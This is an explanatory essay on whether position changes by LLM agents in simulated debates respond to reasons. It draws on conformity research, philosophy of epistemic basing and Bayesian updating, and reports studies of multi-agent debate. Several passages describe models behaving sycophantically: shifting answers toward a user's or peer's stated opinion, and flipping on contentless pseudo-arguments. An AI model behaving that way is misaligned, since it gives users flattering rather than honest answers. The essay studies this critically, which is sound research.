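# Why simulated negotiations and debates between language models often fail to explain a change of stance

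## What happens when a simulated agent changes its stance?

Large language models are programs that continue text. Researchers can have one play a participant in a discussion by giving it a role, some instructions and the conversation so far, then asking for the next message. The literature calls a model used this way an agent, and several agents in one conversation make a simulated debate, deliberation or negotiation. The transcript reads much like a human one, in that agents take sides, answer each other and sometimes change position, usually giving a reason. Researchers read it to learn why an agent changed position, but the reason the agent gave may have little to do with what caused the change.

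People run these simulations for different purposes. Researchers in opinion dynamics model how individual views add up to consensus or polarization, but they have little data that follow the same people over time. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers conversations between agents as a partial substitute. Deliberation among real citizens is slow and expensive, and *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes the appeal of a cheap preview that could show policymakers which arguments come up, which groups might side with each other and how views shift once people have heard the other side. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) mentions negotiation and conflict resolution as further uses. Engineers have several agents argue over a question with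 a known answer, which *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) describes as a way to improve factual accuracy and reasoning.

How much it matters why an agent changed its stance depends on what the simulation is for. The engineer can check the group's final answer against the key, although Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* that agreement is ambiguous even then, because an agent that joins its peers may be correcting an error or adopting one. The policymaker has no key. Suppose the rural agents become less opposed to a fuel tax after someone mentions rebates. The simulation is useful for designing the tax only if the rebates caused that change.

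### How a simulation runs

Jang and colleagues' design is a convenient example because they publish their prompts. They put Korean policy questions to agents built on six models. One discussion goes as follows.

1. The program writes a role prompt for each agent. It tells the model to answer as a South Korean citizen and lists an age, sex, region, education, occupation and household, followed by a short life story.
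2. Each agent answers the policy question alone by choosing one of two positions. On environmental problems, for instance, the choice is between stronger penalties and voluntary efforts by citizens and firms. The researchers then fill a room with six agents, three from each side.
3. The first agent speaks. Its prompt holds the issue, the two positions, a note that nobody has spoken yet and a request for a view in two to four sentences.
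4. The program adds that message to a shared transcript and hands the whole transcript to the next agent. All six speak once per round, in random order, for three rounds.
5. After every round the program puts the original two-way question to each agent again, in a separate call. The answer never enters the conversation.

Nothing persists inside the model between calls. An agent's only continuity is the text that the program pastes into its prompt, so a changed stance is, mechanically, a different output from a longer prompt. Chance can also change the output. Jang and colleagues generate the spoken turns at temperature 1, a setting at which the model picks among likely words at random, so the same prompt can yield different messages. In their basic version, the speaking prompt leaves out the agent's own first answer, so an agent can seem to change its mind even though that prompt never included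 its earlier position.

Other designs use different prompts, which affects what a change of stance could mean. He and colleagues assign each agent a stance on a five-point scale, from strongly positive to strongly negative, and ask for a first message that expresses it. Each later prompt includes the other agents' messages and an instruction to combine them with the agent's own previous opinions. The opening instructions allow an agent to keep its view, but an agent that moves toward the group after being told to combine opinions is at least partly following instructions. The researchers chose this wording to mirror the DeGroot model, a classical account in which each participant's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions: x(t+1) = Wx(t), where x(t) lists the opinions in round t and each row of W holds the weights that one participant gives to all the participants.

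*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) drops the discussion altogether. Its prompt contains a question, the agent's current opinion and an aggregate summary of its peers' opinions. The agent answers "yes" or "no", and that answer becomes its new opinion. The agent has hardly anything to respond to except where its peers stand.

In a long conversation, the program must choose which earlier material to include in each prompt. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), which simulates people who talk to one another and to a chatbot, adds each reply to the agent's memory but keeps only the last four interactions, so the next prompt omits anything older. More elaborate systems store far more than a prompt can hold and use retrieval. Before each turn, the program searches the store for entries relevant to the topic and inserts only those. *ScioMind* (2026) has four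 layers of memory, for episodes, general knowledge, reflections and the task at hand, and uses retrieved entries as anchors that make an agent's stance harder to change. It places itself in a line of work that began with *Generative Agents* (2023), whose agents used memory and reflection to maintain believable social behaviour. With retrieval, two successive prompts to the same agent can differ in their background material as well as in the latest message.

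In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), 18 to 42 agents form a network copied from real Twitter connections. Each agent sees only a limited feed and chooses from nine actions, including posting, reposting, liking and doing nothing. One or two agents have instructions to persuade the rest.

### Public statements, private answers and an older distinction

An agent's stance is the position it gives on a stated question, as an option, a number or a sentence. It is a public statement if the other agents can read it. A private answer comes from a separate call to the model that the other agents never see, as in step 5 above.

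An agent's measured stance can change without the agent saying so in its posts. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* measures stance after each round with a seven-point question. It uses the probability p<sub>k</sub> that the model gives to each option k, rather than just the option the model picks, to compute the weighted average b = Σ p<sub>k</sub>(k − 1)/6, which runs from 0 (full opposition) to 1 (full support). The agents being persuaded rarely mentioned shifts in b in their posts.

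An agent's private answer is still only a measurement of its stance. In Jang and colleagues' design, the agent receives the private question along with the full transcript, including its own speeches, so the discussion can shape the answer even though nobody else reads it. In Qian's *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), at each turn the model writes a reply, a label for how far it agrees, an answer option and a short position, and the other agents see only the reply. Qian treats these as separate outcomes, none of which establishes an underlying belief.

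Social psychologists made a similar distinction for people in the 1950s. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, asked students to match the length of a line after a group of confederates had unanimously chosen a wrong match. People make this mistake less than 1 percent of the time when alone, but the 123 subjects went along with the wrong majority in 36.8 percent of their choices. In interviews afterwards, some of those who yielded said they had concluded that the majority was right, while others said they had not wanted to spoil the experimenter's results. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguished informational influence, which leads a person to take what others say as evidence about reality, from normative influence, which leads a person to meet others' expectations, even by saying things the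 person disbelieves. Their subjects made 7.08 errors on average when face to face with the majority and 5.92 when they answered by button from behind a partition. The difference is modest, but it would probably have been larger if all the subjects had understood that they were anonymous.

Kelman's (1958) theory, in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, distinguishes three kinds of response to social influence. Compliance is going along to win approval or a reward, or to avoid a penalty. Internalization is taking on a view because it fits one's own values. Identification lies between them and depends on a relationship that a person wants to keep. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, describes the experiment. Black college freshmen heard one of four taped interviews about school segregation and then filled in three questionnaires under different conditions.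 When the speaker's power came from control over resources, the change in attitude depended on whether the speaker could see the answers. When it came from credibility, the change appeared whether or not the speaker could see them. A simpler classification has two terms, compliance for agreeing only in public and acceptance for coming to hold the view in private as well.

Ni and Zou take a distinction from theory about people and ask whether an agent that joins the majority has changed its mind or only its statement. It is unclear how much of that theory fits language models. But researchers can still borrow its procedure and ask the agent again where the other party cannot see the answer. They don't have to assume that a language model wants approval to do this.

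### One exchange, seven explanations

In this invented exchange, two agents discuss whether voting should be compulsory. One plays a retired electrician from a small town who distrusts the government, and the other plays a civics teacher. Before the discussion, the electrician agent picks "oppose" and writes that staying at home on election day is a choice like any other. The teacher agent replies that politicians neglect groups that seldom vote, and that a compulsory system can let people hand in a blank ballot, so nobody has to back a candidate. The electrician agent then writes: "That's a fair point. If I can hand in a blank ballot, nobody is making me support anyone, so I mostly agree with you now."

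It looks like a small success for the teacher's argument. At least seven explanations fit the words.

- The agent accepted the argument. The blank ballot does answer the objection about free choice, and a poor argument in its place would have left the agent at "oppose".
- It deferred to the other participant. A bare "I support compulsory voting" would have moved it just as far, and the blank ballot merely supplied something to say.
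- It moved toward what its partner seemed to want, a tendency known as sycophancy. "That's a fair point" is how an agreeable assistant opens a reply to almost anyone.
- It drifted out of its role. The distrustful electrician faded as the conversation grew, and the underlying model's own leaning took over. Jang and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which partisan debaters slid toward the model's default position whatever persona they had.
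- It would have changed on any second asking. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o agents another look at multiple-choice questions on which the agents had disagreed, and 37 percent of the answers changed although the agents saw nothing from their peers. On the Korean policy questions, a plain repeat of the survey changed 16 percent of answers in the main model.
- Retrieval returned different text. The first prompt happened to include a stored memory of an unfair fine from the town council, and the second a memory of a proud first vote.
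- It sought a compromise. "Mostly agree" leaves room for an objection to fines that the agent has simply stopped pressing. *Beyond Preset Identities* (2026) describes adaptation of this sort, in which an agent changes in some respects and a preference persists.

These explanations can also combine. An agent might take the argument as a reason to move one step and move another out of deference, and the sentence would read the same. Only the first explanation makes the change a response to reasons, which roughly means that the change depends on the merit of what the other side offered.

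Yang and colleagues call this difficulty "attribution". They write that an agent can sound more moderate because it has accepted evidence, but also because its persona has drifted, it is echoing its conversation partner, or it has inherited biases from the model. They argue that a reader cannot tell from the transcript alone whether the agent has updated on evidence or whether prompting, retrieval or text generation has produced a superficial shift. An agent that keeps its stance is also hard to interpret, because a change in the prompt or the retrieved material may make it look stubborn even if it is not resisting the argument.

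Yang and colleagues also write that "remembering an argument is not the same as accepting it as evidence". The electrician's reply repeats the point about blank ballots, which shows little more than that the point was in the agent's prompt. They add that people may soften their language without moving on the main question, so even a human who said "I mostly agree" would need a follow-up question. Their system therefore computes an agent's stance outside the language model, by a stated rule. An ordinary agent's stance exists only in what the model outputs. Telling the explanations for a change apart requires knowing what would have happened with a worse argument, with no partner, with the same memories retrieved both times, or with the question put where the teacher could not read the answer. The transcript records a single run, so it doesn't show what would have happened under any of these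 conditions.

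## What would make the change a response to reasons?

Philosophers have a similar problem with free will. Compatibilists hold that a person can act freely even if earlier causes fully determined the act, so they need another way to tell free acts from compulsive ones. In 1998 John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed that the difference is reasons-responsiveness. Roughly, an act is free if whatever produced it would have produced a different act in response to a good enough reason.

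The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* entry gives the example of Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz too much to stop for $100 but needs money and would stop for $1,000. If she would also stop for larger sums and for other incentives of similar weight, her behaviour fits a sensible pattern. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001, it doesn't, even though one reason would have changed what she did. Fischer and Ravizza therefore find weak reasons-responsiveness too lenient, because it requires only that some reason would make a difference. The strong version requires a response to every sufficient reason, so nobody who knowingly does wrong could meet it. Their moderate version requires a coherent pattern of responses. It allows for a Matilda who hears that her mother is badly hurt, agrees that she ought to leave, and keeps dancing. She is receptive to the reason,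 because she recognizes it, but not reactive, because she doesn't act on it.

Fischer and Ravizza write about action, but their demand for a pattern also applies to stances. Suppose the electrician agent in the voting discussion gives up its opposition when the teacher agent mentions blank ballots, but would have kept it if the teacher had made the same point in two sentences instead of one. That agent resembles the Matilda who stops for $1,000 and no other sum. A researcher can't rule this out from one changed answer, and needs to test the agent with a range of arguments. An agent may also show receptivity without reactivity, by writing "that's a fair point" and then choosing the same option as before.

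An agent's behavior in other runs can be evidence about whether it responded to reasons in the original run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which a person's responses to reasons in other situations are evidence that the causes of their actual conduct were also sensitive to reasons. This inference requires the same mechanism to be at work in both cases. Philosophers have to imagine the other cases and disagree about what makes a mechanism the same, but a researcher can rerun an agent with the same model, role, settings and conversation, changing only the argument. Because sampling adds chance, the comparison needs many runs of each version.

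### Having a good reason and changing because of it

In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye describes two students, Anna and Barry, who have the same excellent marks and therefore the same strong evidence that they will get an A. Anna expects an A because of her marks, while Barry expects one because he hopes for it. Both have a good reason for their belief, but only Anna believes for that reason. Barry's belief lacks the link to his marks that epistemologists call the basing relation.

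A belief can be based on a bad reason. *Epistemic Reasons II* contrasts Bobby, who thinks he will meet an old friend again because he read it in a fortune cookie, with Jessie, whose beliefs were caused by a brain lesion. The fortune is Bobby's own reason, though a poor one, while the lesion explains Jessie's beliefs without being her reason for them. An agent's change of stance counts as reasons-responsive only if it is based on the argument and the argument's merit affects whether the agent changes its stance.

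Most accounts of basing say that the reason must cause the belief, but causation alone is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* entry gives Alvin Plantinga's example of someone who suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops a cup of tea and scalds a leg. Seeing Sylvia helped to cause the belief "my leg hurts", but it is not evidence that the leg hurts. An argument can affect an agent in a similar way. The teacher's argument makes the prompt longer, which may weaken the effect of the role description at the top, or it contains the word "politicians", which makes the program retrieve a different memory. If the researcher deletes the argument, the change of stance disappears, even though the point about blank ballots did not contribute to it. Replacing the argument with a worthless one of the same length and vocabulary is a better test than deleting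 it.

Other accounts come close to describing an experiment. Kevin McCain's account, which the encyclopedia also covers, concerns what would happen to the belief if one intervened on the reason and set the other causes aside. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) summarizes a dispositional account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or drop the belief if they lost the reason.

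A change of stance is hard to explain when the new belief has more than one possible support. Keith Lehrer's superstitious lawyer believes that a client is innocent of a murder because the cards say so. The lawyer then finds and understands a complicated but sound proof of innocence. But everyone, including the lawyer, badly wants the client to be guilty, and only the lawyer's faith in the cards is strong enough to overcome that wish. Lehrer thought that the proof could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman was unconvinced, because the lawyer held the belief only because of the cards. Goldman's reading is the useful one for explaining a change of stance, since an agent facing a unanimous majority and a good argument may restate the argument perfectly and still have moved only because of the majority.

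A researcher can also wrongly conclude that an agent was unresponsive to an argument. This can happen when the argument and the majority would each have been enough to move the agent, because removing only the argument then doesn't change the result. The encyclopedia illustrates this kind of redundancy with a table that has four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, where either the four or the fifth would hold it up. To rule this mistake out, a researcher needs runs with both the argument and the majority, with each alone, and with neither.

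### Four conditions for an agent

Applied to simulated agents, these ideas suggest four conditions.

1. The change follows good arguments and not worthless ones. The electrician agent should move on learning that voters may hand in a blank ballot, and stay put after an equally long and friendly message that has no bearing on free choice.
2. The argument causes the change. With the argument gone and everything else in place, including the other agents' positions, the agent should move less or not at all.
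3. The change carries over to related questions. If blank ballots answer the objection about free choice, the agent should also become less opposed to compulsory voting in a union election that allows them. It should object again if a new rule makes everyone choose a candidate.
4. The change lasts as long as the argument stays in the agent's memory.

The last condition is weaker than the one we might set for a person, because of how a model stores information. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) distinguish the knowledge in a model's parameters (the weights set by training) from the information in its context (the current prompt). A simulated discussion changes only the prompt, so an agent can keep a new stance only if something in the next prompt produces it again.

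This makes persistence hard to interpret. In a program that keeps only the last four interactions, the teacher's argument soon drops out, and an electrician agent that then returns to "oppose" may still have responded to the argument while it was there. Alternatively, the program may drop the argument but keep the agent's own statement, "I mostly agree with you now", and the stance could then persist because the model stays consistent with that statement. People also keep beliefs after forgetting how they formed them, and the encyclopedia notes that most of us couldn't say how we learned that tigers are native to Asia. With an agent, a researcher can find out what is sustaining the stance by deleting the argument and leaving the statement, then doing the reverse.

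### How far an argument should move an agent

An agent can move in the right direction and still move too far. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a probability, gives the size of the step. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H), is the probability of the evidence E if the claim H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. When E is an argument, the ratio measures how much more likely one is to encounter such an argument if H is true than if it is false.

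Suppose an agent assigns a 30 percent probability to the claim that a small fine would raise turnout, then hears an argument with a likelihood ratio of 4. The agent's original odds are 3 to 7. Multiplying them by 4 gives 12 to 7, which is a probability of 12/19, or about 63 percent. An agent that moves to 95 percent has given a good argument too much weight, and one that moves only to 35 percent has given it too little.

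If five agents make that same argument in different words, a listener reading the transcript can easily mistake the paraphrases for five independent pieces of evidence. It then multiplies the odds by 4 five times, or by 1,024, and arrives at about 439 to 1, or 99.8 percent. But once the argument has been made, hearing it again is no more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, so each repeat has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the right answer is still 63 percent.

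Nobody can measure the likelihood ratio of a real message. Shapira and colleagues accept this and use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging updates, without assuming that models follow it. On a question such as whether voting should be compulsory, it is also unclear what the probability would refer to, though the rule still applies to factual premises like the one about turnout. Even without exact numbers, the rule implies that stronger evidence should move an agent further than weaker evidence, that repetition should not move it, and that evidence for the other side should move it back.

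### When it is reasonable to follow other agents

By the same arithmetic, giving way to others is not always a fault. Take a factual question with two possible answers, A and B, and a peer that is right 80 percent of the time whichever is correct. The peer answers A with probability 0.8 if A is correct and 0.2 if B is, so an answer of A, even without an argument, has a likelihood ratio of 4. This is the same ratio as for the argument above, so it should also move an agent from 30 to 63 percent confidence in A. If a second, independent peer of the same quality agrees, the agent's confidence should rise to 87 percent.

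So an agent that changes its stance without being given an argument may be doing what the evidence supports, which complicates the second condition. If a majority alone moves the agent as far as a majority with an argument, the argument probably didn't cause the change, but the change may still have been sensible. Some of Asch's subjects said they yielded because they had concluded that the group was right.

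In a simulation, however, the peers are often copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the second peer is a copy that repeats the first one's wrong answers 70 percent of the time. To be right 80 percent of the time overall, it must repeat the first one's right answers 92.5 percent of the time. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.925/0.70, or about 1.3, and should raise the agent's confidence from 63 to only 69 percent. If the copy repeats every answer, the ratio is 1 and the second vote adds no evidence. Researchers can estimate how many independent voters such a group is equivalent to, and the number can be far smaller than the number of agents.

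Reasonable deference should depend on how reliable the peers are and how independently they reached their answers. Deference also transfers poorly to new cases. For example, an agent that understood a peer's argument for compulsory voting has reason to treat a ballot with a blank option differently from one without, but an agent that learned only that a competent peer favours compulsory voting does not.

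### Sycophancy and ordinary updating

Sycophancy raises the same difficulty, since a partner's opinion is usually worth something as evidence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far a model shifts beyond what the opinion justifies. They used uncertain questions, such as how an unfinished conversation will end, whether an act is moral, or whether people in a given country would find some behaviour acceptable. Each model received a piece of evidence and estimated the probability of an outcome under three prompts. The first contained no opinion, the second mentioned that a person with a common first name believed the outcome would occur, and the third replaced that name with "I". The change from the first prompt to the second estimates the effect of any opinion, and the change from the second to the third isolates the effect of attributing the opinion to the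 user.

Atwell and colleagues measured each step as a change in log odds. The user step was positive and statistically significant in all six unmodified models they compared this way, but its size varied widely. For GPT-4o mini, a third party's opinion moved the log odds by 0.323, and attributing the opinion to the user added only 0.075. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the third party's opinion had no significant effect, and the user step was 1.163. If these are natural logarithms, the user step alone would raise an estimate of 50 percent to 52 percent for GPT-4o mini and 76 percent for Llama. Both models moved toward the user, but most of GPT-4o mini's shift would have occurred if the opinion had been a third party's.

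The separation is imperfect. Atwell and colleagues point out that quoting a stranger on only one side may hint at what the user thinks. A user might also know more about the question than a stranger with a random name, which would make some of the extra movement reasonable.

They also checked the models against Bayes' rule. Each model gave its own prior and the two likelihoods for the evidence, and the researchers compared the posterior these implied with the one the model stated. This needs no answer key, so it works for moral questions, though it tests only whether a model is consistent with itself. Sycophantic movement raised GPT-4o mini's error by 0.097 where the model had already gone past its own Bayesian answer, and lowered it by 0.104 where the model had fallen short. A model can thus move closer to its Bayesian answer because it was trying to agree. However, the computed posterior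 includes the evidence but leaves out the opinion, so a model that gave the opinion sensible weight would also register as further off.

Shapira and colleagues go further and argue that sycophancy about facts is largely ordinary updating that gives too much weight to what the user says. They gave multiple-choice questions to two OpenAI models, the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and the larger Claude Opus 5. For the main tests, they kept questions the models had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a tempting wrong option. They varied the source of the endorsement, from the user or an acquaintance to an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. The models followed false claims from all these sources, but far more often from the credible ones than from the user. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20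 to 50 to 90 percent. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, the models that switched mostly went with the source. The user still had somewhat more influence than an acquaintance, which agrees with BASIL.

If the models were seeking approval, they should give way less when the user can't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see it or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both cases, and separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer. This is decent evidence against a calculated attempt to please, but weaker evidence against a habit of agreeing left by training for approval, because such a habit wouldn't depend on who sees the answer. The models were also told in both cases that only factual correctness would count, which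 may have reduced the incentive to flatter.

The comparison of the two Claude models matters most for anyone choosing a model for a simulation. On these figures, Opus 5 is harder to move than Sonnet 5 but no better at telling good grounds from poor ones. On half of these questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the added sentence pointed to the correct answer. Opus adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and Sonnet 78 percent, which makes Opus look much less sycophantic. When a credible source made the same suggestion, Opus adopted it 27 percent of the time and Sonnet 98 percent. The credible source therefore raised adoption by only 6 points for Opus, against 20 for Sonnet. Instructions to resist the user's suggestions also made models less willing to follow reliable sources, and training against sycophancy could have the same effect.

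Giving in to user pressure and following reliable sources seem to depend on some of the same weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported giving in to users, and set them to zero. The share of answers that flipped under user pressure fell from 57.4 to 37.5 percent, while zeroing 1,000 similar weights at random left it unchanged. The model also became less responsive to correct answers from reliable sources, with the average shift in log odds falling from 6.14 to 2.86. Its general abilities hardly changed. When the researchers searched again using only examples of models following reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same. Repeating the original search on fresh examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85 percent, so the two behaviours share some of these weights but not all.

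Another result from these experiments bears on the first of the four conditions. After the model had answered, some test messages merely insisted on a wrong option. Others were phrased as arguments but had no content, for instance asserting that "the relevant principle" favoured the option without naming one. On one set of questions, bare insistence flipped 38.1 percent of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and the empty arguments flipped 72.1 percent. For Llama the figures were 84.7 and 89.7 percent. A user who claims to have reasoned about the question perhaps offers slightly more evidence than one who only insists, but hardly enough to justify the increase for Qwen. These are small models, and the result may not hold for stronger ones.

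### Whether an agent needs to have beliefs

Philosophers who discuss the basing relation usually take reasons and beliefs to be mental states. If a language model has no mental states, an argument cannot become the basis of its belief, and to say that an agent accepted an argument is at best a metaphor.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, defends the literal reading. According to functionalism, a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so a model with internal states that play the causal role of beliefs has beliefs. Critics often object that language models are "stochastic parrots", which predict text without understanding it. Sekatskaya replies that this confuses the training objective with the mechanism that meets it, because the best way to predict text may be to build an internal model of the world. Researchers have found states inside models that work somewhat like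 human concepts, though Sekatskaya grants that the extent of the similarity is still an open question. Sekatskaya credits current reasoning models with weak reasons-responsiveness, the grade that Fischer and Ravizza considered too lenient.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that models trained on human feedback cannot respond to norms at all, including norms of belief such as the norm against asserting things without adequate evidence. A system governed by norms must refuse to trade away some limits, and must stop when it is about to cross one. Training on feedback combines every value into a single reward score, and on Sarma's account a model trained this way can only maximize. The argument is weak where it infers how the trained model works from how it was trained. Reward shaped the weights, but a model with fixed weights does not use a reward when it answers, so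 researchers have to find out what its computations do. Sekatskaya's distinction between objective and mechanism also applies here.

Researchers who run simulations don't need to wait for this dispute to end. Atwell and colleagues define a model's "belief" as the probability it states when asked, and they call such statements "behavioral commitments" that may or may not match anything inside the model. The four conditions also rely only on what a model says, since each compares an agent's answers across runs. They can even reveal differences among the things Sarma calls instruments. Sarma compares a courtroom recording with a witness who gives the same accurate statement, and holds that only the witness is obliged to be truthful. A language model may be like the recording in that respect. But unlike a recording, a model can give a different answer depending on the argument it hears, and an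 experiment can measure how much the argument matters.

The drawback of the operational definition is that a stance always depends on how the question is asked. When Atwell and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 1B each question five times with random sampling, instead of once without it, the user effect fell from 1.163 to 0.350.

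## Do agents really change position, and would they have done so alone?

Before testing whether an agent changed its stance in response to reasons, a researcher needs to establish that the stance changed and that the discussion caused the change. Transcripts are unreliable evidence of either.

### Agreeing with a message and changing an answer

Qian tested whether debate changes stances at all, using 50 multiple-choice questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection drawn from cross-national opinion surveys. Topics included confidence in universities and whether Ukraine should join NATO. Committees of two or three agents debated each question. Some committees ran entirely on GPT-5.6 Terra, others on three models from the GPT-5.6 family, and the rest on models from three developers (GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling). Each agent first chose an option alone and wrote a paragraph defending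 it. The agents then replied to one another, for four turns in the two-agent debates and five in the three-agent ones.

The program also set the tone of each turn. In friendly turns, it told the speaker to look for common ground and concede readily. In hostile turns, it told the speaker to stress-test every position and not to agree just for the sake of consensus. Neutral turns had no such instruction. Qian fixed the schedule of tones before the debates began, so a difference in agreement between friendly and hostile turns is an effect of the instruction.

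Qian then took five measurements, or "layers", from the same debates:

- how far the agent reports agreeing with the message it is answering, on four levels from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree";
- how much agreement an outside model finds in the text of the reply;
- whether the agent's option or main conclusion has changed since its previous turn;
- how the probabilities behind its answers move;
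- whether its last option differs from its first.

The agents' reported agreement closely followed the tone they were told to take. Depending on the committee, they labelled 70.7 to 96.3 percent of their friendly replies "strongly agree", but only 9.5 to 19.3 percent of their hostile ones. The outside model, which saw neither the label nor the instruction, chose the same label for 82 to 92 percent of the replies it read, so the tone had changed the text as well. The agents also tended to agree without being told to, labelling 65 to 92 percent of their neutral replies "strongly agree". Only 9 of the 7,797 replies in the study were labelled "strongly disagree".

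The agents rarely changed their answers. The option an agent chose at its last turn matched its first choice in 92.2 to 96.6 percent of comparisons. Mixing models from different developers increased disagreement in the debates but did not make answers less stable. In two-agent debates under hostile instructions, agents in mixed committees leaned toward disagreement in 43.7 percent of replies, compared with 12.0 percent when both agents ran on the same model. But in every type of committee, agents switched options on only about 4 to 5 percent of turns.

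The label refers to the message rather than the survey question, which helps explain this gap. In one debate, Inkling and Terra both completely disagreed that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. On a hostile turn, Terra backed Inkling's conclusion but objected to calling university a fundamental right. Inkling accepted the correction, rewrote its reasons and kept its answer. A count of concessions in the transcript would include this one, although the two agents already agreed on the survey question. Qian kept questions on which the agents agreed from the start, and a stable answer to one of those is not a sign of stubbornness.

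Most switches happened after a peer pushed back and the agent strongly agreed with the pushback. In committees from a single model family, whether they used one model or several, the agent changed its option every time this happened. In mixed committees it did so 55 percent of the time, though each of these figures is based on 20 turns or fewer. For example, Terra had answered that homosexuality is "not a moral issue". Inkling argued that people ordinarily hear the survey question as one about accepting gay people and their relationships, and Terra switched to "morally acceptable", which reflected a change in how it read the question more than a change in its view of homosexuality.

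Qian takes these switches as cases where a peer's argument persuaded the agent. That may be right, but the design makes the pattern look more consistent than it is. The agent writes its reply, label, option and position in that order, in a single output, and the prompt requires the option and position to be consistent with the reply. An agent that has just written "I find your contextual point persuasive" is therefore instructed to choose an option that fits. The option is also not a private answer, since it comes from the same call as the reply.

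Qian also tested whether stronger opposition would produce more change. In 300 cases from the mixed two-agent debates, Qian privately instructed one agent to argue against the message it was answering. The agents facing this opposition leaned toward disagreement in 76.0 percent of their replies, compared with 25.7 percent in the natural debates. Yet they changed their option in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.4 percent without the instruction.

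### Weaker support for the same answer

An agent's stance can weaken even if it keeps choosing the same option. Qian could check this for Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, which return the probabilities of the words they generate. Before a turn, Qian showed the model the discussion in a separate call, with reasoning switched off, and asked for the letter of one option. From each agent's second turn on, the probability of the option it already held went from 92.1 to 95.5 percent for Qwen and from 96.3 to 96.9 percent for Inkling. Pushback from the peer made little difference. After it, the probability rose by 3.0 points for Qwen and fell by 1.3 for Inkling.

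A much larger shift came earlier. With only the question in its prompt, Qwen gave the option it had chosen a probability of 45.9 percent. By its first turn in the debate, when the prompt also contained both agents' opening answers, that probability had risen to 93.0 percent. Inkling's rose from 77.7 to 98.7 percent. Qian attributes the jump to the agent having stated an answer at all. The peer's answer may also have contributed, but the result suggests that an agent's firmness in a debate comes largely from reading its own earlier words.

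The second probability test comes closer to isolating the effect of the argument. Qian showed the model the position paragraph it had written earlier and asked how far it still agreed, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). One version of the prompt contained the peer's real reply, and the other replaced it with a sentence about a moderator noting the time, repeated to about the same length. When the peer had leaned toward disagreement and the agent then did the same, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument. Across all cases of pushback, Qwen's most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 pairs, compared with 1 of 87 when the peer had strongly agreed. Inkling's most likely rating stayed at "completely agree" in 44 of 52 pairs after pushback.

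So what the peer wrote did affect Qwen, and the length of the prompt can't explain it. We can't tell from this comparison whether the merit of the argument mattered, because the filler contains no argument.

None of these runs shows how the agents would have answered if asked again without a debate. On average, 3.4 to 7.8 percent of options differed between the first and last turns, and asking repeatedly might produce that much change by itself.

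### Asking again without peers

Hao and colleagues built their experiment around this problem. It compares three versions of the same second round.

1. Five agents, all running on GPT-4o, separately answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice exam questions.
2. The researchers keep the questions on which the five agents do not all agree. There are 1,048, of which 1,040 have complete data, giving 5,200 first answers to follow.
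3. Each agent answers again in three separate calls. All three show it the question and its own first answer, without the reasoning behind that answer, and ask it to reconsider. The first call adds nothing else. The second adds the answers of the four other agents, and the third adds their answers and their reasoning.

The first of these calls is a no-peer control, in which the agent answers again without seeing anything from another agent. All three calls start from the same first answer and none uses another's output, so the researchers can compare what one agent does with and without its peers.

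Agents changed 36.98 percent of their answers in the control, 46.85 percent when they saw their peers' answers, and 50.56 percent when they saw the reasoning too. More than a third of the answers changed without any discussion, so someone who ran only the full debate would credit the discussion with too many of the changes.

Hao and colleagues then sorted the 5,200 answers into five categories by what the agent did across the three calls.

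| Category | What the agent did | Answers | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Wrong to another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration instability | Changed its answer in the no-peer control | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Strict conformity | Kept its answer in the control, but took a peer's answer on seeing the peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Reasoning-only peer adoption | Kept its answer in both of those calls, but took a peer's answer on seeing the reasoning as well | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
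| Other | Changed in some other way, for instance to an answer that no peer had given | 143 | | | |
| Stable | Kept its answer in all three calls | 1,687 | | | |

Removing the 1,923 answers that changed in the control leaves 3,277. Of these, 960 changed in response to a peer's bare answer, or 29.3 percent, which Hao and colleagues call the strict-conformity rate.

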